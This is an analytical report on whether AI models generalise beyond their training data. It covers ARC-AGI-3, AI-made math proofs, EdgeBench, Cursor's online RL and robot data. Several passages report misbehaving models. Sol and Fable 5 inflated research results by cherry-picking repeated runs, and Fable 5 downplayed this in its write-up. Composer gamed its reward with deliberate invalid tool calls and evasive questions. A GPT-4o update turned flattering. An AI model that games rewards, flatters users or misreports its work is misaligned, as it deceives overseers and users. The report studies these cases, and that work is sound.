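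Models have also improved at Slay the Spire, a better-known strategy game. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that frontier models could barely beat the game a few months earlier, but now win over 90% of the time at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. This is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because players have written a great deal about the game. Still, fast progress at both games suggests that the gains weren't specific to Earthborne Rangers.

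### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests how quickly a model can work out something new. Its turn-based games come with no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark, every frontier model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%.

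OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 99.9% for Astra. According to a footnote, Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed to better match real use.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long games. The table gives Astra's scores at different levels of reasoning effort:

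| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest setting than without it at the highest. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best standard run.

Since the adapter adds no training data, much of the failure in the standard harness must come from lost reasoning rather than missing skill. The same applies to Sol. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a test in which preserving Sol's private reasoning and using compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Treating the original score as a measure of what Sol's training lacked would therefore exaggerate the gap. But the harness doesn't explain all of Astra's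 advantage, because Astra's standard score of 62.7% is well above even Sol's improved score.

#### Actions compared with people's

ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep an advantage here even after AI could solve the games.

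Astra needed less experience with each game than the typical successful human player, which is strong evidence that models don't always need far more experience than people to learn something new. Astra had a great deal of earlier training, but the players had also spent their lives handling objects and playing other games. The result doesn't extend to skills that take a person months to learn, because each game is small, follows fixed rules and has a definite goal.

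Astra's notes show part of how it did this. It developed a shorthand for the objects in a game and the order to move them in. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through a maze, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It checked the program's predictions against what happened. Agents had likewise used Python to write programs in rare languages. A model that can turn an unfamiliar problem into code can use its coding skill, for which it has plenty of training data.

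#### Whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games

ARC Prize took the headline scores from a semi-private set of games, so Astra is unlikely to have practised on them. But anyone can play the public games, and a developer could build thousands of new ones in the same style for RL. ARC Prize doesn't say in its analysis whether OpenAI did this. OpenAI states that the changed settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but this statement covers only the harness, not the training data.

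The rise from below 1% to nearly 100% could come from either broad improvement or targeted practice. If OpenAI trained Astra on similar games, the result shows transfer to new games of a familiar kind, as the experiments with smaller models also showed. If it didn't, the result is much stronger evidence of general skill. OpenAI could largely settle this by disclosing whether Astra's RL environments included games with hidden rules.

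### Inventing a training method

Solving a small game takes much less originality than inventing a method that experts don't yet have. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether models could invent such a method by asking them to match a recent human invention they had never seen.

The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary RL with a checker gives the model only a score for each attempt. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as the error message from a program that crashed. It adds the feedback to the model's input and recalculates how likely the model would be to write each token in its original attempt. Training then moves the model towards these revised probabilities. Ideally, the tokens that caused the crash become less likely and the probabilities of the others barely change,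 so the model learns much more than it would from a score alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method, with no internet access. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. The figure was only 15% when scores were compared after similar amounts of time, and Sol seems to have achieved this gain by copying older methods. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

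Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from whichever happened to score well. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Researchers therefore had to check everything the models reported.

These results fit the claim that models are weak outside their training data, but they compare models to an unusually high human standard. SDPO worked well enough to publish, and most researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't have invented it. Epoch AI would have to give several researchers the same task and budget to find out whether a model matches a competent researcher. A single paper also can't show how often models would match human inventions.

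Other experiments support the same conclusion. The AI company Prime Intellect gave Fable 5, Sol, Kimi K3 and other models a research problem to work on without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, and the most successful components all resembled published ones. Buntz describes another study in which agents had six days and $3,000 for each research project. They could review the literature, write code and run experiments, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

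#### Why newer models can't settle it

By the time Owen and Bye finished, OpenAI and Anthropic had released newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention the method, but the model had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

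We can't tell from Astra's score whether it could have invented the method, because it may have remembered the method from its training data. Its failure to match the original paper doesn't show that it lacks original ideas either, since it already had the idea and still couldn't carry it out fully. Fable 5 also failed to match the paper when Owen and Bye gave it the full text. So having a description of a method, whether in the training data or in the input, doesn't guarantee that a model has the skill to use it. Depue and others might answer that a paper records only the finished result, and that a model also needs the failed runs and corrections. Giving one model the paper and another the researchers' full logs would test this.

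### Open problems that AI has solved

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, AI has done much more than match a recent paper. The main results are case reports, because the companies don't publish how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. These reports can show that such results are possible, but not how often AI achieves them.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. On 8 September, OpenAI published a proof that it can, given a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all the agents ran throughout, that equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. The models in Epoch AI's test had far less opportunity to search.

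Seven weeks later, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to set n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every combination takes about 2^n steps. The hypothesis was that, for some δ > 0, no algorithm can solve every case in 2^(δn) steps. OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes only 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning the exponent grows more slowly than n. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

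Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input on 16 October, ten days before OpenAI's release. The close timing makes it less likely that either company depended on a rare dataset of its own. Text and methods common to both are a more plausible explanation.

In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices. The school method takes about n^3 operations for n-by-n matrices, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies the work by 2^2.25, or about 4.8. Decades of research had brought the exponent down to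 about 2.37.

These last two results are hard to explain as repetition of the literature. Many papers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and many researchers expected the matrix multiplication exponent to be 2. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have answered both questions wrongly.

People had a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026) reports that a draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians confirmed within hours that the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, compiled without errors. It is unclear how much of the central strategy came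 from Alpöge and how much from Claude, so the proof is weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

### What the proofs owe to existing mathematics

The AI can't have simply copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had them. But a new proof can still rely largely on old methods, as in OpenAI's work on gaps between prime numbers. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this to 240, and Astra then helped reduce it to 186. The new bound is a large improvement, but it continues a line of work that people had started.

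Training data would then contribute methods rather than answers. On a small scale, Ruis and colleagues found that documents showing how to calculate a slope helped a model with other slope problems. Models have also trained on a great deal of mathematics, so even when a problem is unsolved, its subject and most of the techniques for attacking it are well covered by the training data. The proofs therefore show that models can do more than repeat what they have seen, but not whether they could do equally original work in a field with few written methods.

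A harder test would remove the methods from the training data too. A developer could train a model only on text from before 2013 and ask it to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, which Yitang Zhang first proved that year. Success would show that the model could supply the missing step itself. The developer would have to keep later mathematics out of every stage of training, including the graded tasks used in RL.

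#### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

It is disputed whether the methods in the Navier–Stokes proof came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Alpöge, and says OpenAI took up their approach after hearing of the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen it. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool during the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model.

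If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important part of the idea and the agents carried it through. That would still be much more than copying, since the published proof was new. If OpenAI is right, the agents found the approach too. The dispute also shows that an idea may not be new to a model even if no paper has been published on it. Users type unpublished work into AI tools, and outsiders can't check which of it a developer trains on.

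On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. Terence Tao discusses it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). The proof relied heavily on AI, so it doesn't provide a purely human result to compare with OpenAI's.

#### Practice against a checker

Mathematics also has an advantage that most work lacks, because a developer can use the proof checker Lean as the grader in RL. The model can break a hard theorem into easier statements and practise on those, so it has a practically unlimited supply of problems. Even if this counts as making data, as Patel argues, nobody has to record mathematicians at work. The proofs therefore support his account of RL, but they weaken the case for collecting human records in fields that have such a checker.

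Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but an expert still has to confirm that the statement expresses the intended problem. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of the company's AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics. The 1,147-page written proof had not been released.

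The need for a good checker may explain why models have solved famous problems but failed to reinvent SDPO. A training run takes hours and gives a noisy score, so Sol and Fable 5 could get apparent gains by repeating runs. Lean, by contrast, rejects a faulty proof no matter how often a model submits it. Another possible reason is that Epoch AI's test used older models and much less computation than the Navier–Stokes search. Some of the difference may therefore disappear when newer models attempt an invention that isn't in their training data.

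### Historical ciphers

Few people can break historical ciphers, and the solutions to unsolved ones cannot be in the training data. AFP reports in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) that people using general-purpose models have solved dozens of them. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped solve most of the ciphers on it since mid-September.

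Tomokiyo's list is better evidence than a collection of successes because it also counts the unsolved ciphers. It is also some evidence against the claim that rare skills lag behind common ones. Codebreaking is a rare skill, yet general models became good at it within weeks of Astra's release, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI had set out to collect data on it.

But codebreaking combines more common skills. A codebreaker needs to know the language and period, count how often symbols occur, write programs to test keys, and recognise when the output makes sense. Models have abundant data for each of these skills, so if they can combine them, they don't need many examples of codebreaking itself.

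A solution to a cipher can also be checked by whether it gives readable text, if the message is long enough. A simple cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! possible keys, or about 2^88. A random letter carries about 4.7 bits of information, but a letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5, because the rest is predictable. Each letter therefore provides about 3.2 bits of evidence about whether a key is right, so with more than about 28 letters (88/3.2), probably only the correct key gives readable text. Historical ciphers often have special symbols for names and whole words, so the same check needs a longer message.

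A model can try thousands of keys on a cipher and check whether each one works, even if nobody has solved that cipher before. An accountant deciding how to treat an unusual contract has no such check.

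## Learning from tools, workplaces and users

An accountant may not learn whether they handled an unusual contract correctly until an auditor or a court reviews it. To practise such work, a model probably needs access to the places where people do it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues that research inside an AI company can't replace this access. He is responding to a common forecast that AI systems able to do AI research will soon make themselves better than people at everything. Outside coding, he expects progress to depend on the "laborious, painful and expensive deployment of AI into the real world".

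### Why practice might need real work

Reed observes that models become good at what they practise. A model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. Mechanize says one engineer spends about a week building each of its RL environments to fix one failure in a leading model. If RL produced general ability, Reed would expect AI companies to have demonstrated it by now, though he admits that RL may generalise better than Mechanize's description suggests.

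Learning a task by practice requires a record of people doing it, or a chance to do it. For most tasks, Reed says, the web has only descriptions, commentary and advice. He compares this to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the main exception because the text is itself the work. Reed guesses that without the internet, AI developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to get models to program as well as they do now. He thinks most other kinds of work are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

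Better sample efficiency wouldn't help, in his view, because a learner that needs a thousand times fewer examples still learns nothing from none.

Simulation could supply practice without records, but one of Reed's two objections is that a developer can't tell whether a skill learned in simulation is real. He notes that software projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs. A system trained against such a grader can raise its score without getting better at the job. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

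His other objection, which he considers more speculative, comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Whether a product is good depends partly on what millions of people choose to buy, and those choices don't exist until somebody offers the product. Even a perfectly intelligent simulator would lack that information.

This second objection is true but doesn't show that models will lack skill. Human product managers don't know in advance what customers will buy either, and find out by running trials. To match a practitioner who has the same information, a model only has to run trials and interpret the results equally well. The objection does rule out a system that can predict which products will sell without any trials outside the data centre, which is the forecast Reed is attacking.

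The claim about missing records is also too strong for some skills. Few people break historical ciphers, but models became good at it by combining common skills. Reed's argument works best for jobs with a step that no common skill covers and nobody has written down.

### Learning on arrival

People do well in unfamiliar workplaces because they learn as they go, and a model might do the same. Ryan Greenblatt made this case on the Dwarkesh Podcast when Patel raised similar doubts. A developer would train the model in a huge number of varied environments where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. Resources would be limited, and mistakes could leave the model worse off. Greenblatt expects the model to acquire a general skill of learning unfamiliar work quickly. At the chipmaker TSMC, for example, it would start with little knowledge of the company's processes and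 learn them on the job, through something like scaled-up in-context learning.

He sees early signs of this in programming. By his estimate, a current model can spend an hour on a large code base and understand it about as well as a person does after a few weeks. After that it improves little, and it remains well short of someone who has worked on the code for two years. Older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet perhaps reached the understanding a person has after a day. He bases these comparisons on impressions rather than measurements. He would also bet that most of a current model's training environments look very different from the work people give it, and that transfer and a small amount of realistic data make up the difference.

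Patel replied that a very smart graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thinks a good generalist would do well after some time to practise and talk to people, because most fields are fairly shallow. Patel's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a developer can't simulate a trade negotiation or a year of running a business, so it can't easily check whether the skill has transferred. Greenblatt suggested testing models on real tasks that last a few days and seeing whether their performance carries over to longer ones. He also said that AI could transform the world through research and engineering alone, even if it stayed mediocre at politics. Even if he is right, some jobs may still need their own data.

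Reed doubts that a developer could perfect a method of learning on the job without a varied set of real problems to test it on. But developers can test learning on tasks they have kept out of training. Epoch AI did this with its board game, where newer models improve with practice. A game is an easy case, though, because it gives a clear score at the end of every playthrough.

Reed and Greenblatt both expect a model to learn from real work, but they disagree about how much of it the model needs. Once a model starts a job, it has some relevant data to learn from, so its sample efficiency matters a great deal. If a week of experience is enough, each workplace can supply its own, but if the model needs the experience of a thousand workplaces, somebody has to collect and combine it.

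### Four ways to use real work

Connecting a model to an accounting firm's systems could improve the model's work in four ways, which people often fail to distinguish.

| Mechanism | Example | What changes | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool supplies information | The model looks up a client's contract | The model's current input | The user, on this task |
| The model keeps notes | It writes down how the firm treats such contracts | Files it can read later | The same firm, on later tasks |
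| A developer retrains on records | Training includes thousands of past cases and their results | The weights | Everyone who uses the new version |
| A developer trains continuously on responses | An accountant's acceptance or correction becomes a reward | The weights, over and over | Everyone who uses the next version |

Only retraining and continuous training change a model's weights, so only these methods can test whether real-world data gives a model skills it lacked. A model can read in a contract what the parties agreed, but not how an experienced accountant would judge it. Notes can record some of that judgement if the model can put it into words and rereads the notes when it needs them.

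The mechanisms also need different permissions. A firm can let a model read its files without letting the developer train on them. The firm then gets much of the benefit for itself and has less reason to share its records with a developer that also serves its competitors.

### Twelve-hour tasks with feedback

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, is the largest published test of learning during a task. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games, and agents work on each one for at least 12 hours. Experts spent an average of 57 hours per task on those for which the researchers recorded their time.

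An agent in EdgeBench can get feedback by running its own tests in its workspace any number of times. It can also submit its work to a separate judge, which scores it against hidden cases or criteria and returns a result. The model's weights stay the same throughout, so any learning comes from the agent's input, its files and the feedback. EdgeBench therefore tests the first two mechanisms, despite its subtitle about "learning from real-world environments".

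#### Reading the curve

On a single task, progress is jagged, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far follows a smooth curve:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

Here t is the time spent on the task, Smax is the score at which the curve levels off, tmid is the time the agent takes to reach half that score, and b is how sharply the score rises. For Claude Opus 4.8, a rough fit to the published averages gives Smax = 55, tmid = 0.8 hours and b = 1. These values predict 39.3 points after two hours, 45.8 after four and 51.6 after twelve. The measured scores were 39.0, 45.7 and 51.3.

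With these values, the agent gets halfway to its ceiling in 48 minutes and nine tenths of the way in 7.2 hours. Another 12 hours would raise the score only from 51.6 to 53.2. If the curve holds, giving this model more time is a poor way to reach 80 or 90 points. A newer model, or the same model with better tools, could have a higher ceiling.

Zhu and colleagues derive the curve from a theory that solving one part of a task makes neighbouring parts easier for the agent. Under this theory, progress is slow at first, fastest in the middle, and slow again when little remains. The close fit only weakly supports the theory, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. Their formula had a typical error of 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 to 0.404 for three alternatives.

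#### Learning or lucky attempts

A best-so-far score can't fall, so it would rise with repeated attempts even if the agent learned nothing. To separate learning from repetition, Zhu and colleagues tested Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks in two ways, with the same 12 hours for each. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, each starting from nothing, and only the best result counted. The continuous run scored 43.0, compared with 36.1 for the separate attempts, so the agent gained about 7 points from experience beyond what repeated attempts achieved.

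An agent's performance also depends on how much it can keep in its input. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours when it could hold a million tokens than when it could hold 200,000. Both versions could save notes to files, but the gap was still 4.4 points after 12 hours, so notes did not fully substitute for keeping more of the history in the input.

#### Faster learning in newer models

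To compare model generations, the researchers chose 18 tasks on which models scored similarly on their first attempt, about 7 points on average, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. That gain grew roughly eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A line fitted through the leading models shows the gain doubling about every three months.

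A larger share of newer models' submissions improved on their best score, which suggests that they used the feedback better and didn't just submit more often. But similar first attempts don't prove that the models knew equally much, since a newer model might have knowledge that only becomes useful later in the task. A faster model can also do more in two hours. The trend can't last long on this scale either, because a model that starts at 7 out of 100 can gain at most 93 points.

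The result favours Greenblatt's view over Reed's, at least for tasks with good feedback. Models got much better at learning on the job in well under a year. The changes in their training are unknown and could have included practice on similar long tasks.

#### How close the tasks are to real work

ByteDance Seed's own project page, *EdgeBench* (2026), states that "every workspace, feedback signal, and judge approximates real practice". The tasks resemble real work in some respects. The software tasks use production-grade code, and many of the scientific ones use real research data. The 19 professional tasks, which include auditing suspicious insurance claims and checking cross-border compliance, would each take an experienced person about three days.

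The feedback is much less realistic. In a task to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, a GPT-5.5 agent submitted its work 224 times in 12 hours. Only 27 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0. The judge also scored each part of the analysis separately, so the agent could find and work on its weakest part. No client would review 224 drafts in a day, and a scientist working on a new signal has no published answer to compare with. For professional work, the judge uses written criteria in place of a client, so its feedback can't reflect preferences that the people who wrote the criteria didn't know about, which is Reed's objection to simulation.

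The researchers also chose tasks that let an agent improve continuously, which excludes work where useful feedback is rare. The leaderboard has no human scores, so Opus 4.8's 47 points on professional work can't be compared with a practitioner's score.

### Training on users' responses

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has published some of the clearest results from training on real use. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer can accept it with one key. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how they based the model's rewards on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Every 1.5 to 2 hours, Cursor could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

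In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when its estimate of p is lower. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

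Multiplying the two figures gives 0.79 × 1.28, or about 1.01, so users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before and saw far fewer bad ones. That makes the product more pleasant to use, but the model seems mostly to have learned when to make a suggestion. The figures are only weak evidence that it learned to write code it couldn't write before.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions to its work. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights and checks the new version on standard tests. In a comparison on live users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users were 3.13% less likely to send a dissatisfied reply,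 and responses came 10.3% faster.

They use real sessions because a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. Even the computer is hard to copy well enough. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a fake environment. Training on live sessions avoids this problem, and the gains show that a model can still learn from users' reactions after a lot of simulated practice.

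The gains are small, however, and Cursor compared versions of its own product. It didn't compare a model trained on users' responses with one given the same amount of extra training in simulated environments. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether models learn something from real use that they can't learn from simulation, or just get more practice. Programming is also a favourable case, because users can run the code and usually respond within an hour.

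#### When users' reactions mislead

Composer also learned to exploit the way Cursor turned sessions into rewards. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on purpose when it was likely to fail, to avoid a penalty. Later, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

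Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users, who are trying to get something done and will complain if they can't. That holds when users can tell that something is wrong, but they often can't. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

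OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. In small live trials, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

Although the feedback came from real users, it pushed the model in the wrong direction. Ratings measure whether an answer pleases the user, which is a poor guide to its quality when the user can't judge it. A programmer finds out fairly soon if code doesn't run, but a client who gets reassuring, incorrect tax advice may rate it highly and discover the mistake two years later. So users' reactions are probably least reliable in professional fields where people seek advice because they lack the expertise.

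### Recording people at work

Recordings of skilled people avoid this problem because the example comes from someone who knows the job. But they can be hard to get even from a developer's own staff, as Meta found when it tried to capture its employees' keystrokes.

Even a complete recording needs work before a developer can train on it. A model that imitates a log of clicks will also imitate detours and mistakes. For reinforcement learning, someone has to turn the recording into a task with a starting point and a grader, for example by using the employee's finished file as a reference answer. If there are several acceptable ways to do the work, a grader that relies on that file may reject good answers.

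AI companies can also collect records as a by-product of using their own models, as Anthropic does. Reed accepts that a company can be its own customer in coding and in some marketing, communications and legal work, and thinks such data could be especially valuable to Google. But these companies employ many programmers and few claims handlers or nurses, so their own records mostly cover the kinds of work that already produce the most data.

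A developer could get records of other jobs by running businesses in those fields. Reed imagines Anthropic building factories and paying the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He considers this possible but slow and very expensive, so progress would still depend on how quickly the company could expand into the rest of the economy. For this reason, he thinks AI companies may choose to take over industries one at a time.

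### Agents inside users' accounts

Personal agents could provide records of ordinary office work on a much larger scale. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced always-on agents called Dots. Each has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half, CNA reported in October.

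Such an agent can see the request, the relevant emails and files, the steps taken and often the other party's reply. This is close to the record Reed says is missing. Permission for the agent to read this record does not necessarily allow a developer to train on it.

OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* distinguishes between using data to answer the current request, saving it to memory, and training models on it. On personal plans, the "Improve the model for everyone" setting controls whether OpenAI may train on eligible conversations, and some connected apps have further restrictions. OpenAI doesn't train on data from business and education workspaces by default. These rules cover connected apps in general and don't mention Dots by name. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI also doesn't train on data from companies that build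 on its models through its programming interface unless they opt in.

Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that most major chatbots are trained on consumer conversations unless the user opts out.

These defaults are a problem for the claim about real-world data, because developers get conversations from personal accounts, while much of the skilled work they lack data on takes place in business accounts. Some professionals do use personal accounts for work, and a business can agree to share its data, but a firm with valuable records has good reason to ask for something in return. Reed thinks the owners of such data have far more bargaining power than they realise.

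#### People who never agreed

Connecting an email account also exposes everyone who has written to its owner. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many global technology companies on behalf of the EU, addressed this in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026). It said that several companies, which it didn't name, had planned to train models on data that agents extracted from private messages. The regulator considers this a breach of EU data protection law, and the companies have now committed not to do it.

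The regulator also told companies that they may not train on sensitive categories of data, such as health records, unless they fully comply with the law. It has secured commitments on this from several companies too, and talks are continuing.

The plans are some evidence that developers expect private messages to be valuable for training. The regulator's position removes a large source of these messages in Europe, and its objection would be hard to resolve with a better consent form. Users can consent only for themselves, not for a client, patient or colleague who has never heard of the agent. Much professional work consists of exchanges with such people.

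Confidentiality creates a similar problem for firms. A law firm usually can't hand over a client's file for training, and removing the names may also remove the details that explain the lawyer's decision. The firm could instead use a private copy of a model trained on its own records. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A private copy would protect the records better, but other firms wouldn't benefit from what the model learned.

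### Rare cases and slow outcomes

Even with full permission, a workplace may not produce enough feedback. Individual results are noisy, so a developer needs many of them to tell a real improvement from chance. Reliably distinguishing a 52% success rate from a 50% one takes roughly 10,000 cases with each version of a model, or 20,000 in all. Cursor's Tab model handles that many requests in about four seconds, while an insurer that settles 5,000 unusual claims a year would need four years to reach the same number.

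A developer could get more from each case by using written corrections as well as whether the attempt succeeded, as SDPO does with error messages. People seem to learn jobs largely this way, but each correction takes an experienced colleague's time, which brings back some of the expense of paying experts.

Delayed outcomes cause a different problem. Cursor tries to train each version on sessions that the same version produced, because older data makes training harder and more likely to exaggerate a habit. If the outcome of some work takes six months to arrive, a company on a five-hour cycle could have released nearly 900 newer versions by then. It would be rewarding choices that its current model might no longer make. A slower cycle would reduce this problem, but the model would improve only a few times a year.

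Jackson and colleagues expect a milder form of this as coding agents take on longer tasks and users respond only every few hours. They think the feedback will be clearer because the user will be judging a finished result. That seems plausible for a program, but the result of a business decision also depends on competitors, prices and luck, so waiting longer can make it harder to tell whether the decision was good.

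Developers can train a model on an early sign of a slow outcome, such as a supervisor's approval of a claim. The model would then learn to satisfy supervisors even when they are wrong, so someone would still have to compare the approvals with what eventually happened. That comparison could use far fewer cases than training needs. Real outcomes may therefore be most useful, at least at first, for checking the graders whose judgements are used in training.

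## Learning from sensors: robots, vehicles and laboratories

In physical work, success or failure is often clear within seconds, as when a robot picks up a cup or drops it, but records of how to do the work are scarce. A recipe can include an instruction to whisk eggs, and a video can show someone whisking them, but neither records how hard the person gripped the whisk or how the bowl pushed back. A robot needs this information as motor commands, many times a second, and the web has almost none of it.

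Robotics is the clearest test of the claim about real-world data because developers have to collect nearly all the records of movement themselves. They therefore know how many hours of data they have, and can train the same model on a twentieth of it to see what changes. Web data also contributes, because many robot models start from a model trained on images and text, which can already recognize a spatula and predict where dirty plates go.

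### How developers collect robot data

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025) reviews the main ways to collect robot data. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. The table combines his account with what developers say about wearable devices.

| Source | What it provides | What it lacks |
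|---|---|---|
| A person operating a robot remotely | Video with the exact position of every joint | Volume, and movement at natural speed |
| People wearing cameras and motion trackers | Hand movements at natural speed, in many places | The robot's own body, and usually forces and touch |
| Internet video | A very wide range of activities | Precise movement in three dimensions |
| Simulation | Unlimited attempts, with motor commands | Accurate friction, bending and contact |
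| The robot's own attempts | Its own mistakes and their results | Tasks it can't yet attempt |

Remote operation gives the cleanest data, but it is slow and each operator needs a robot. Internet video is plentiful, with about 35,000 years of footage on YouTube by Goldberg's estimate, but software can't reliably recover exact finger movements from a flat image. Simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but badly for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

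Developers have therefore turned to recording people. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has collected a million hours of first-person video with head and hand tracking, and released 100,000 of them in November. The tracking makes it easier to convert a person's movement into a robot's. But the recordings don't include joint torques, touch, or the motor limits of any particular robot hand.

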